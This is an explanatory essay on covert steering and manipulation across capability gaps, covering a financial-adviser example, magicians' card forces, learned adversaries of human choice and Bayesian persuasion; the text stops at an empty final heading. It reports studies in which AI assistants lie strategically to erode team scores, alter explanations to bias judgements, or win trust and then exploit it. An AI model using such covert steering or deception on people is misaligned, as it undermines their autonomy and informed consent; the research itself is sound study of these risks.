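# Steering a less capable agent without its awareness: manipulation, undue influence and informed consent under large capability gaps

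## What it means to steer someone who does not notice

One agent (the steerer) steers another (the target) by choosing the target's inputs or options to make a particular choice by the target more likely. People steer one another all day, mostly openly and without harm. Philosophers, courts and, more recently, AI researchers worry about a narrower set of cases, in which the target believes the choice is its own and the steerer understands the target far better than the target understands the steerer.

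Suppose a financial adviser's client of fifteen years has just retired and must decide what to do with a lump sum. The adviser earns more if she buys an annuity, a contract that turns savings into a fixed income for life. He knows that she reads the first thing in a folder closely and skims the rest, that her mother ran out of money at eighty-eight, and that she distrusts anything like a sales pitch. So he leaves out the brochure and gives her a folder with a newspaper feature about people who outlived their savings at the front, a history of stock-market crashes behind it, and a fair comparison of four products at the back. Every page is accurate. She thinks it over for a weekend and buys the annuity. If a friend asks why, she gives decent reasons, and the annuity may even be the right product for her.

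### Ways of getting someone to choose

Most words for what the adviser did already imply a judgment, so they need to be defined first. Rational persuasion changes a mind by offering reasons and evidence that the target can assess. The adviser would have used it if he had laid out the fees and payouts of each product and argued for the annuity. Coercion gets someone to act by threatening to make the alternatives worse. In *The Concept of Power*, the political scientist Robert Dahl gives the example of a professor who tells a student to read a certain book over the holidays or fail the course.

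Deception is the attempt to make someone believe what the deceiver thinks is false, and it does not require a false statement. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a person who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about recent crashes that really happened. A nudge, as Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler use the word, is a subtle, non-coercive influence built into a decision to get people to choose better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) uses the example of a surgeon who quotes a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate. Some evidence suggests that more patients agree to the operation when they hear the survival rate.

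Manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that works against the target's ability to respond to reasons, as when someone makes a friend feel guilty about a reasonable preference. Philosophers dispute its exact definition. It also overlaps with the other categories. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, and whether a given nudge is manipulative remains an open question.

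"Steering" is a neutral term that covers all of these forms of influence. Noggle (2021) makes a similar point in *Manipulation in Politics* about Dahl's concept of power, which includes physical force, coercion, manipulation and rational persuasion. Steering is slightly narrower because it works through a person's choices, which excludes dragging someone through a door.

Steering can work through the target's situation as well as the target's mind. Noggle retells a case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow in which a man named Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him and the admitting officer refuses. Smith says he will climb the water tower and make a scene, does so, and returns half an hour later with policemen who recommend keeping him overnight. Smith steers the policemen through inputs, by changing what they believe, and the officer through options, by leaving him no workable alternative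 to admitting Smith. The officer's view of whether Smith is ill has not changed. Redrawing electoral districts is different because it can change who wins without changing anyone's vote.

### Four things the target may not know

The phrase "without awareness" can refer to four kinds of ignorance. A target may not know that anyone is influencing it, what the influencer wants, how the influence works, or that it would have chosen differently without the influence. The retired client knows that her adviser put the folder together, but she does not know about his commission, gives no thought to the order of the pages, and would deny that the order made any difference.

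Any of these can be present while others are missing. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides neither the pressure nor the aim, and sometimes gets the phone. Othello knows that Iago is talking to him and that the talk is moving him, but he wrongly believes that Iago means well. The surgeon's patient knows that the surgeon is giving advice and can probably guess which option the surgeon prefers, but may well not notice that the decision depends partly on which of two arithmetically equivalent figures the surgeon chose to give.

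*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), a review that includes original experiments, describes one in which people were influenced without noticing. In it, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered an apparently unrelated set of questions. Some had learned the pair "ocean-moon", which was expected to prompt the answer "Tide" when they were asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the cue doubled the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but almost none offered them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

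People can be unaware of an outcome even when they know everything else about how it came about. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic ran a one-week marketplace in which its Claude models bought and sold goods for 69 employees. Everyone knew that AI agents were bargaining and what they were bargaining over. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that the stronger models got better prices and that the people with weaker agents did not know they were losing out.

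*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports a recent trial in which the same people noticed some of these things and missed others. Fifty specialists in causal inference used an AI coding agent to analyse a dataset and recommend whether to keep a policy. For each of several judgement calls, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that option. The analysts knew that they were working with an agent and could read its arguments, but they did not know that it had been assigned options to favour. Afterwards they remembered most of their decisions correctly, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. But 77% repeated the agent's talking points when they justified their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

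Influence is covert when the target does not notice, and could not easily notice, its existence, aim or workings. Ignorance of the outcome alone does not make influence covert, because a person can understand an influence completely and still misjudge whether it moved them. With AI systems, people can be unaware of how the influence works in several ways. Carroll and colleagues note that people may not know a system's decision procedure, how it was trained, or that it is operating at all, and that it is unclear which of these matters most. The system's designers may not understand its strategy either.

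A target's own account is limited evidence of what influenced them. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewer raised it, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. People in their studies also often credited a cue that had made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people pick whatever cause seems plausible rather than finding the real one by introspection, and are right when the real cause happens to be plausible. They admit to choosing situations in which they expected people to go wrong, so any general error rate drawn from these studies should be treated with caution. They also admit that their own predictions about which cues would work were no better than their subjects'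 reports.

### What a capability gap consists of

The adviser need not be cleverer than his client, who may have taught mathematics for thirty years. His advantage is specific to the decision. A capability gap, in this sense, has four parts:

- a better model of the target: he can predict which page will move her, and she cannot predict him nearly as well;
- more information: he knows what each product pays him and which products he left out;
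- control over options: he decided that the comparison would cover these four products and no others;
- speed and volume of communication: he can write every day, to her and to two hundred other clients, while she has one weekend to check what he sends.

One part of a capability gap can be large while the rest are small. A committee's chairperson may know no more than the other members and still set the order of votes. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), which grew out of a flying club's vote on its fleet of aircraft, found that within a range of circumstances, controlling the agenda seems enough on its own to determine what a group decides. A teenager has less money, less information and fewer options than a parent, but often understands the parent very well.

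The volume of tailored messages is easy to underrate. Carroll and colleagues relay a point from the legal literature that firms tailoring advertising to one person at one moment of the day may generate too many versions to monitor them all. Each target sees only one version and has nothing to compare it with.

Dahl allowed either party to be an individual, a group, an office, a government or a nation-state, but he considered only human beings. AI systems can now be either party. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) made the AI system the adviser in a randomised experiment on 233 people's financial and emotional decisions. In *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) made AI agents the target, adapting a decision task first designed for people. In Anthropic's marketplace, AI systems were on both sides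 and people bore the results.

The size of the current gap between people and AI systems depends on which ability is being compared. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) draws on dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants and reports that AI systems can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. That finding alone does not show whether the advantage comes from knowing more, modelling the listener better or writing faster.

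### A measure of steering power

Different cases are easier to compare if we can measure the size of the effect, and Dahl supplied most of the method. He measured one actor's power over another as the probability that the second responds if the first does something, minus the probability that the second responds if the first does not. If the student has a 1% chance of reading the book unprompted and a 99% chance when the professor threatens to fail him, the professor's power over his holiday reading is 0.98. A polite request that leaves the chance at 1% shows no power.

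A steerer, though, gets to pick what to send. So the measure needs the best of the available inputs, which can be written *m*:

steering power = max over *m* of P(wanted choice given *m*) − P(wanted choice without the steerer)

Suppose that 25% of clients like the retired teacher choose the annuity when left alone with the four products, and 52% choose it when given the best folder the adviser can assemble. His steering power is then 27 percentage points. Suppose also that the folder dissuades nobody who would otherwise have bought the annuity. Of every hundred clients who get the folder, 52 buy the annuity, including 27 who would not have done so otherwise. All 52 can say "I would have chosen this regardless", but only 25 of them are right. None of them can tell by introspection which group she is in, although the effect is clear when clients who got the folder are compared with clients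 who did not.

This is an aid to explanation, and one of its weak points is the baseline. "Without the steerer" is fairly easy to picture when the steerer is a human adviser. Carroll and colleagues ask what it would mean for a system that selects what people read online. It could mean a random selection, posts in chronological order, a competitor's system, or no platform at all. Each gives a different second term, and so a different answer.

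The maximum is also hard to measure, because no experiment tries every input. A trial that correctly estimates the effect of one message gives a lower bound on what the best message could do. In the trial with the 50 analysts, participants went with the agent's lean on 86% of the analytical decisions, 36 points above the 50% expected by chance. The study's own estimate is 72 points, because it compares agents leaning one way with agents leaning the other. Neither figure exactly measures steering power, because the trial did not show what the same analysts would have chosen alone, and its agents kept to an honest case instead of looking for whatever input worked best.

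The target also limits how high the number can go. If 90% of clients already want the annuity, nobody can have more than 10 points of steering power over that choice. Dahl warned against adding up such figures across cases. He could get ten students to attend a Friday examination almost without fail, while the New Haven police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought nobody could say who had more power, because no valid scale combines the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability.

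The measure also doesn't distinguish between methods. The adviser's effect would be 27 points whether he had argued openly, lied about the other three products, or chosen the order of the pages. This leaves three questions open. How far can steering go when the capability gap is wide enough, and what stops it? What, if anything, is wrong with it when every page in the folder is true and the client is content? Could her consent make it right if she had told the adviser in advance to choose her reading for her, but couldn't see how he would choose?

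## How predicting a person's choices becomes steering them

The adviser chose his client's folder well because he could predict how she would read it. Prediction becomes steering when the predictor also controls what the target receives, because the predictor can then send whichever input is most likely to produce the desired response. Magicians have long done this with rules of thumb, and researchers have now built software that does it with models fitted to data.

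### The steering loop

The process has five steps, and a steerer who stays in contact with the target can keep repeating them.

1. Observe the target. The adviser has fifteen years of meetings and letters from which to learn what his client reads, asks about and ignores.
2. Fit a model. He turns those observations into something that predicts her response to inputs she has not yet seen. "She reads the first page closely and skims the rest" is a crude model of this kind.
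3. Search. He thinks of different folders, uses the model to predict what she would do with each, and picks the one most likely to end in a sale.
4. Deliver. He gives her that folder.
5. Update. If she comes back with questions about fees, he has learned something about her, and he will put together the next folder differently.

The client sees the folder but not the search that produced it. A steerer with a good model of her can test thousands of inputs on the model quickly and without alerting anyone, whereas testing them on her would take years and make her suspicious. The model only has to rank the folders correctly, not explain her behaviour, so the adviser can succeed even with a mistaken theory of why the first page matters so much.

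### What a model of the target is worth

Suppose a steerer wants people to accept an offer and can describe it in two ways. There are two equally common types of people, X and Y. Their chances of accepting the offer under each description are as follows.

| | Type X | Type Y | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framing 1 | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| Framing 2 | 40% | 70% | 55% |

A steerer who cannot tell the types apart gets 55% with either framing. One who always knows the type sends framing 1 to X and framing 2 to Y, and gets the average of 80% and 70%, which is 75%. Most steerers will be somewhere in between. If the steerer guesses the type correctly with probability *q*, its correct guesses succeed 75% of the time. Its wrong guesses send framing 2 to X and framing 1 to Y, and these succeed only 35% of the time. So:

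P(acceptance) = 0.75*q* + 0.35(1 − *q*) = 0.35 + 0.40*q*

An 80% accurate guess therefore gives 67%. If half of these people would accept the offer with no framing, steering power is 5 percentage points without a model, 17 with the 80% guess and 25 with perfect knowledge. A steerer whose guesses are wrong more often than right would do better to ignore them. The limits of prediction determine how high *q* can go in practice.

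The model helps the steerer here only because the two types respond best to different framings. If framing 1 worked better on everyone, the steerer could send it to everyone and would gain nothing by learning each person's type. An experimenter who compared the two framings on a large random sample would find no average difference between them, even though switching framings changes each person's chance of accepting by 40 percentage points.

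In this example, updating on a single response improves the steerer's results. Suppose the steerer opens with framing 1, then guesses that the person is type X if they accept and type Y if they refuse. That guess is right for 80% of type X and 70% of type Y, or 75% overall, so a second offer to the same person succeeds 65% of the time. This assumes that the first offer does not change how the person responds to the second. Learning the person's likely type did not make the first offer less likely to succeed, since it had the usual 55% chance.

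A few numbers can capture a good deal about how people choose. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) had a language model play classic economic games with short profiles that rated traits such as altruism from 1 to 5. They varied the traits to bring the model's choices as close as possible to those of human players. Across 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people, three traits were enough for a close match: risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust. Individuals' profiles also predicted their choices in held-out games with different rules and actions. The researchers were not trying to steer anyone, but their method covers the first two steps of the loop.

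A steerer may also do well without a detailed model of the individual. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) makes this point about AI systems, comparing OpenAI's o3 model with human persuaders. Theory of mind means working out what another person believes and wants.

### Magicians' forces

A magician who "forces" a card leads a spectator to pick it while the spectator feels free to choose any card. According to *On the cognitive bases of illusionism* (Camí, Gomez-Marin and Martínez, 2020), magicians perfected their techniques by trial and error and passed them on discreetly. They therefore observed spectators and updated their methods over many shows and careers, and a new performer inherits a model of spectators in general.

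The position force is one of the simplest. The magician lays four cards face down in a row and asks the spectator to pick one, expecting them to take the third from their left because it is easy to reach. *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions* (Pailhès and Kuhn, 2020) reports a survey in which 91 magicians guessed, on average, that 57% of people would take that card. In the paper's two experiments, with 200 people in a university cafeteria, 52% took it. An earlier study from the same laboratory had found 60%. A magician who put the wanted card in a random position would succeed 25% of the time, whichever positions people prefer, so putting it third gives a steering power of about 27 percentage points.

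The force weakened when people thought of the task as a decision. The experimenter asked half of the participants to "push a card" towards her and the other half to choose a card and then push it. In the second experiment, 60% of the people who were only asked to push took the third card. Among those asked to choose first, 36% did, which is not far above chance. The longer request did not mention position, so it was a much weaker intervention than openly disclosing a nudge. People who took a different card typically said afterwards that they had first thought of taking the third one but changed their minds.

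Pailhès and Kuhn also tried to measure whether people knew what had influenced them. Those who took the third card felt as free as those who took another. In the first experiment, people who took the third card guessed that 40% of people would have made the same choice, but the true figure was 55%. People who took one of the other cards guessed 38% on average, when the true figure was about 15%. The guesses hardly depended on the card, which suggests that people did not realise one position was special. But both measures are indirect. Someone can know that she took the card that was easiest to reach and still feel free, and the questionnaire did not ask whether position had made a difference.

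Shalom, de Sousa Serro and colleagues (2013) studied manipulation more directly in *Choosing in Freedom or Forced to Choose?*. A professional magician approached 31 people in a shopping mall and tried two forces on each of them. For the visual force, he riffled a deck in front of them, kept one card in view slightly longer than the rest, and asked them to pick a card mentally. For the classic force, he held out the deck and timed his movements so that the card he wanted them to take reached their fingers just as they took one. The visual force worked on 14 people and the classic force on 17, while chance alone would give less than one success on average. Both forces worked on eight people, about the number expected if falling for one force made a person neither more nor less likely to fall for the other.

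After each trick the magician asked how free the choice had felt and told people to use one end of the scale if they felt manipulated. On a scale from 0 (free) to 1 (forced), the average was 0.14 when a force had worked and 0.11 when it had failed, a difference that chance easily explains. The scores may have been low partly because people were answering the magician himself during a show. When 20 other people in a laboratory watched films of riffled decks, their average was 0.46.

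The laboratory experiment also showed that a stronger influence can be harder to conceal. Each card appeared for 82 milliseconds on average, and differences in duration below about 120 milliseconds had no effect on people's choices. Between about 120 and 200 milliseconds, the chance that someone would choose a card rose almost tenfold, to about 10%, while people felt as free as they did at shorter durations. Cards shown for more than 200 milliseconds strongly influenced choices, but people who chose them reported feeling forced. The force therefore worked unnoticed only within a narrow range, where its effect was weaker than at longer durations. Awareness also varied widely among the 20 participants, seven of whom could tell fairly well when the riffle had steered them and five of whom could hardly tell at all.

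According to Camí and colleagues, magicians' routines work on practically everyone. That is possible despite these success rates because magicians don't rely on the force alone. When a spectator in the mall picked the wrong card, the magician produced it anyway by sleight of hand, and nobody caught him. A trick's success rate is therefore a poor guide to how often the steering inside it succeeds.

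### Software that learns how people choose

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced a competition to test whether quantitative models of choice can influence people more effectively than psychological rules of thumb. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) presented a general method for building such models and using them to steer people's choices.

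The researchers trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of past events, on records of people doing a task under ordinary conditions. The network learned to predict each person's next action. They then used it to simulate a person while training a second system, the adversary, by reinforcement learning, because training on real people would have taken far too long. The adversary chose inputs for the simulated person and received a reward whenever the simulated person did what the researchers wanted. Only the finished adversary was tested on human volunteers. In two of the three tasks, the network tracked each volunteer's behaviour so that the adversary could respond to it.

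In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and sometimes won a cent. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not give its target square more rewards, but it could decide when each reward was available. The 157 volunteers chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest. The adversary achieved this largely by placing the other square's rewards on turns when the volunteer was unlikely to choose it. Some simulated people, for example, tended to try the other square once, find nothing and go back. The adversary put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

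The adversary's success depended heavily on how well its model matched the learner it was steering. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got that algorithm to choose the target 73% of the time, but got simulated humans to choose it only 58% of the time. An adversary trained on the simulated humans got them to choose it 76% of the time. Its rate with real volunteers was slightly lower, at 70%, possibly because they came from a different group than the people in the training data. Dezfouli and colleagues also warn that, more generally, the search can lead the adversary into unusual situations that the ordinary data did not cover, where the model may predict poorly.

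In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common signal and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the signals and received no data on how a particular person was responding. People made an average of 11.7 errors over 350 turns, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

In the third task, people received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could send any part of it to the adversary. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the adversary decided how much to give back. A version trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first to win people's trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another version to equalise the two players' earnings, and it narrowed the gap.

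These experiments are good evidence of steering, but they provide little evidence about whether the volunteers were aware of it. The main text reports no test of whether they noticed anything odd, and the sums at stake were tiny.

It is also unclear whether a learned model works better than a good hunch. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the algorithm that outperformed every other entry in Dan and Loewenstein's competition. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues built it by hand on the idea that people are drawn to regular patterns. It worked under the same limit of 25 rewards for each option. As long as a person stayed with the target option, rewards arrived there at regular and slowly lengthening intervals. If the person tried the alternative, the pattern stopped and resumed only after the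 person had settled on the target again. People chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the same rate as Dezfouli and colleagues reached in a separate experiment. The learned approach is clearly more general, because one method handled three quite different tasks without anyone having to guess people's weaknesses in advance.

The handmade algorithm also shows how steering can produce the evidence that seems to justify it. People who rarely tried the alternative seldom found its rewards, so in their experience it paid less, even though the algorithm had given both options the same number of rewards. Sticking with one option cost them money. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly won 28 rewards on average, and the others won 24.6.

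*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) compared a model based on psychological theory with one learned from data. Teams of three students answered 25 trivia questions with the help of an AI assistant. In each round, the students divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whose answers seemed most reliable, and the team scored the points that had gone to correct answers. For ten rounds the assistant was right 75% of the time. After that, it began to choose when to lie, backing the student who had been most accurate so far in rounds when that student was wrong.

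In 12 teams, the assistant planned its lies with a cognitive model in which trust rises and falls with the number of right and wrong answers. In the other 13, it used a neural network fitted to data on how people had actually shared out their points. The neural network predicted people's trust more accurately, and the attack that used it lowered the teams' scores significantly (p < 0.01). Scores also fell under the cognitive model, but by an amount that could be chance (p = 0.12). The difference between the two attacks was significant, but the models may not be the only reason, because the two versions of the assistant also pursued slightly different objectives, and one planned to the end of the game while the other looked five rounds ahead.

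The teams came to distrust the assistant only after it had done significant harm. They also learned the correct answer after every round, an advantage people often lack.

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin studied people who got no such feedback while they were being steered. Participants judged, for instance, whether a defendant would reoffend, after seeing an AI system's recommendation and an explanation of how much each fact about the case had counted. Li and Yin changed only the explanations. They fitted a neural network to the decisions of between 42 and 80 people per task, then searched for explanations that the network predicted would push people towards a chosen answer.

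One set of altered explanations was designed to make people less fair, for example by leading them to expect black defendants to reoffend and white defendants not to. It reduced fairness on at least one of two measures in three of four tasks. Another set, designed to make people more accurate, also worked in three of four tasks. In both cases participants found the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as ordinary ones. These ratings would be expected if participants noticed nothing, but the survey had no question about whether an explanation looked wrong. Explanations also offer fewer ways to influence people than the open conversations in which chatbots have covertly steered them.

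### Images with barely visible changes

The cards, rewards and explanations in these experiments were easy to see. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested image changes that most viewers would dismiss as noise.

Their method comes from research on image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into categories. By calculating how each pixel affects a classifier's answer, researchers can find tiny changes that make it label an elephant as a clock. This is the search step of the steering loop with a machine as the target. Veerabadran and colleagues wanted to know whether changes designed to fool machines would also sway people. If so, a steerer could use a classifier as a rough model of human vision.

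In the most demanding experiment, 389 people saw pairs of altered versions of the same photograph. The photograph might show an omelette, with one version altered to make classifiers lean towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People could look for as long as they liked before saying which version was more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck. When no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, they chose the predicted version 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A classifier not used to make the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time. Larger changes, of up to 16 steps, affected people more, and the average over all sizes was between 5 and 7 percentage points above chance.

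A steering effect of two points is very small, and the experiment was designed to detect even a faint influence. An omelette looks nothing like a cat, so people had almost nothing but the changes to the pictures to base an answer on. When they only had to say what a single picture showed, they made few mistakes, even with the largest changes.

Researchers also dispute how much people and classifiers have in common. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, re-examined earlier experiments in which people guessed what label a classifier had given to a nonsense picture. In the original report, about 90% of participants agreed with the classifier more often than chance. But with 48 labels to choose from, people picked the classifier's label for only 10% of the pictures on average, against 2% by chance. In a new experiment with four labels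 per picture, agreement was 49.8% when the wrong labels were random. It fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected by chance, when every label matched something visible in the picture, such as its colour.

This criticism came before the 2023 study and concerns mostly different pictures, so it does not refute the two-point effect, but it shows how much such results depend on the alternatives people are given. Veerabadran and colleagues warn that a weak effect on individuals could still be reliable across a large population. They also raise the possibility, which they did not test, of making a politician's photograph look more trustworthy.

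### Why the target does not notice

In most of these experiments, people could see what was influencing them. Spectators saw the row of cards, and players saw every reward they won. But they could easily miss the connection between what they saw and what they chose. An experimenter finds that connection by comparing people under different conditions, which a single target cannot do.

These results fit well with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people infer a plausible cause for their choices and do not observe the real one. Someone who has just been asked to take part in a magic trick is unlikely to think they chose a card because it was the easiest to reach. On this view, people don't notice steering while the real cause of their choice seems irrelevant, but they do notice it when that cause becomes conspicuous, as it did with the cards that stayed in view too long.

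The stockings experiment, though, showed a preference for the right-most pair only across the group. Virtually all the shoppers denied that position had influenced them. Many must have been wrong, but some may have been right, and the experiment could not identify which. The experiments with cards leave the same uncertainty about individuals.

Experiments on choice blindness, which Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues introduced in 2005, avoid this problem. Rensink and Kuhn (2015) describe the method in *A framework for using magic to study the mind*. Participants see two objects and pick the one they prefer. The experimenter uses a magic trick to swap it for the other object, then asks them to explain their choice. People who miss the swap give reasons why the object they rejected is better. The experimenter knows, for each individual, that these reasons cannot explain the original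 choice. Pailhès and Kuhn cite later studies of choice blindness for the taste of jam, the smell of tea, financial decisions and political attitudes.

Because the swap happens after the choice, the experiments show that people can sincerely defend a choice they did not make, but not what caused the original choice. The participants' mistake may also be reasonable. Rensink and Kuhn note that the method relies on people's conviction that a physical object could not have changed. Someone who is sure of that and finds a particular object in her hand has good grounds for concluding that she picked it. Still, the experiments weaken a common defence against the charge of steering, which is that the target can give fluent reasons for the choice, because giving those reasons does not show that they produced it.

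None of this depends on subliminal influence, which works through stimuli too brief or faint to see consciously. The evidence for subliminal influence is much weaker. Rensink and Kuhn describe the effects of unseen cues on behaviour as reliable but so small that researchers often discount them, and contrast them with the large effects of magicians' forces.

Tests have also given little support to some claims about other subtle influences. Pailhès and Kuhn asked some of their participants to grip a glue stick firmly while choosing a card, because earlier studies had suggested that a firm grip strengthens self-control. The grip made no significant difference to which card people chose. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nudges in which the average effect was negligible after correction for publication bias, the tendency for successful experiments to be published more often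 than failed ones. The two-framings example shows that a negligible average could hide large effects on individuals, but that possibility is not evidence that such effects exist.

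## How true but selected information can steer a rational listener

People who took the third card had a habit that the magician could exploit. But even a listener who has no such habits and reasons flawlessly from everything she hears can be led to choose what a speaker wants, without the speaker saying anything false. Economists have worked out in some detail how this happens and what protects her.

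In their models, a listener who reasons flawlessly starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possibility. When evidence arrives, she uses Bayes's rule to revise the prior into a new set of probabilities, the posterior. Evidence raises her belief in a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. She then picks the action with the best expected result for her.

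### The prosecutor and the judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted, guilty or not, and a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge thinks a wrongful conviction is as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run. The law requires him to report the full result, and the judge knows which investigation he chose.

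If he investigates nothing, she acquits everyone. If he runs a perfect test, she convicts the guilty 30%. He does best with a flawed test that is positive for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Positive | Negative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guilty | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 |

Half of the defendants with a positive result are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions. His steering power is 60 percentage points, since without him she would convict nobody. Her verdicts are right in 70% of cases, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

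The prosecutor cannot get more than 60%. Before she sees the result, a rational judge cannot expect it to move her belief in one direction on average. Her possible posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to her prior. Here she ends at 50% in 60 cases and at 0% in 40, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Now let *c* be the share of defendants she convicts under any investigation at all. Her belief is at least 0.5 whenever she convicts and at least 0 whenever she acquits, so the average is at least 0.5*c*. It must equal 0.3, which gives:

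*c* ≤ 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%

The maximum probability that the target acts is the prior divided by the level of belief at which the target acts. If 30% of defendants are guilty, a judge who requires 90% certainty would convict at most a third of all defendants. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the only constraint on the posteriors is that they average to the prior, so some investigation would produce any set that meets it.

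They find the prosecutor's best investigation with a graph. The horizontal axis is the judge's belief in guilt, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis is the prosecutor's payoff at each belief. The payoff is 0 up to a belief of 0.5, where it jumps to 1. A string stretched tightly over the top of this graph would rise in a straight line from the bottom left corner to the top of the jump and then run flat. At the judge's prior belief of 0.3, the string's height is 0.6, the highest conviction rate the prosecutor can achieve. The string touches the graph on either side of 0.3 at beliefs of 0 and 0.5, the two beliefs he should try to produce. Mathematicians call the string the concave closure of the payoff. If it lies above the graph at the listener's prior belief, the speaker can gain by choosing what the listener learns.

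The method also explains why a partly informative test serves the prosecutor better than a perfect one. He loses nothing by letting the judge become certain that 40 defendants are innocent, because she was going to acquit them anyway. With those 40 ruled out, she believes each of the other 60 is guilty with exactly the probability she requires to convict.

The judge is protected because she knows how the prosecutor produced the evidence. She could always ignore it, so on average she does no worse with it than without it. Kamenica (2019), a review of later research, includes this knowledge in its definition of the theory, which concerns decision-makers who understand how information is generated and respond to it rationally. But this knowledge protects only the judge's own accuracy, not the 30 innocent people she convicts, all of whom she would have acquitted without the prosecutor's evidence.

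Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the prosecutor cannot hide or distort a result once he has it. They argue that this is realistic where the law requires disclosure, or where researchers must register a drug trial before enrolling anyone. A speaker without such a commitment can gain no more than the prosecutor does in their model, so no kind of communication can get this judge to convict more than 60% of the time.

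The ceiling disappears if she is wrong about the test. Suppose she believes that only 10% of innocent people test positive. A positive result then raises her estimate of guilt from 30% to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.07), or 81%, so she convicts. If she keeps this belief whatever the prosecutor does, he can replace the test with one that is positive for everybody. She reasons as well as before, but she will convict all 100 defendants and be right about 30 of them. His steering power has risen from 60 points to 100.

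### Five facts out of twenty

Outside a courtroom, the speaker more often has many true facts and chooses which to share. Suppose that either A or B is true and that a listener gives each a 50% chance. There are 20 relevant facts. Each independently favours A with probability 0.6 if A is true and 0.4 if B is true, so any one fact is weak evidence. A speaker who wants the listener to believe A looks through all 20 and shows her five that favour it.

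A naive listener treats the five as though they had reached her by chance. Each is 1.5 times as likely if A is true as if A is false, so together they multiply the odds on A by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. Her belief in A rises from 50% to about 88%.

A listener who knows how the speaker chose must consider how easily he could find five facts favouring A. He almost always can if A is true, and he can about 95% of the time if B is true, because even then eight of the 20 facts favour A on average. The five facts she has seen are therefore only 1.05 times as likely under A as under B, so her belief in A rises to about 51%. If B were true and she saw all 20 facts, with the typical eight for A and 12 for B, her belief in A would be about 16%.

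The naive listener breaks the averaging rule without knowing it. She nearly always ends up 88% sure of A, whichever hypothesis is true. Suppose a listener acts on A only if she is at least 85% sure of it. A speaker could then get a well-informed listener to act at most 59% of the time (0.5 / 0.85), but this speaker, using only true statements, gets the naive listener to act 97% of the time.

Even slight suspicion helps a great deal. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that only five facts exist and a 10% chance that the speaker picked from 20. Five favourable facts are much easier to find among 20 than among only five, so seeing five raises her probability that he picked from 20 from 10% to about 71%, and her belief in A stops at 62%. She needs to have considered the speaker's rule and to have a rough idea of how many facts he had to choose from, but she doesn't need to know the rule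 for certain.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a similar problem in which a salesman has a fixed number of observations about a product and the buyer can take in only some of them. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Because the observations vary in strength, the buyer learns something about the product even from a hand-picked selection. The model assumes, however, that the buyer knows how many observations there are. Milgrom suggested studying the case where the buyer cannot verify how much information the salesman has, but did not pursue this in that article.

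### How scepticism can force disclosure

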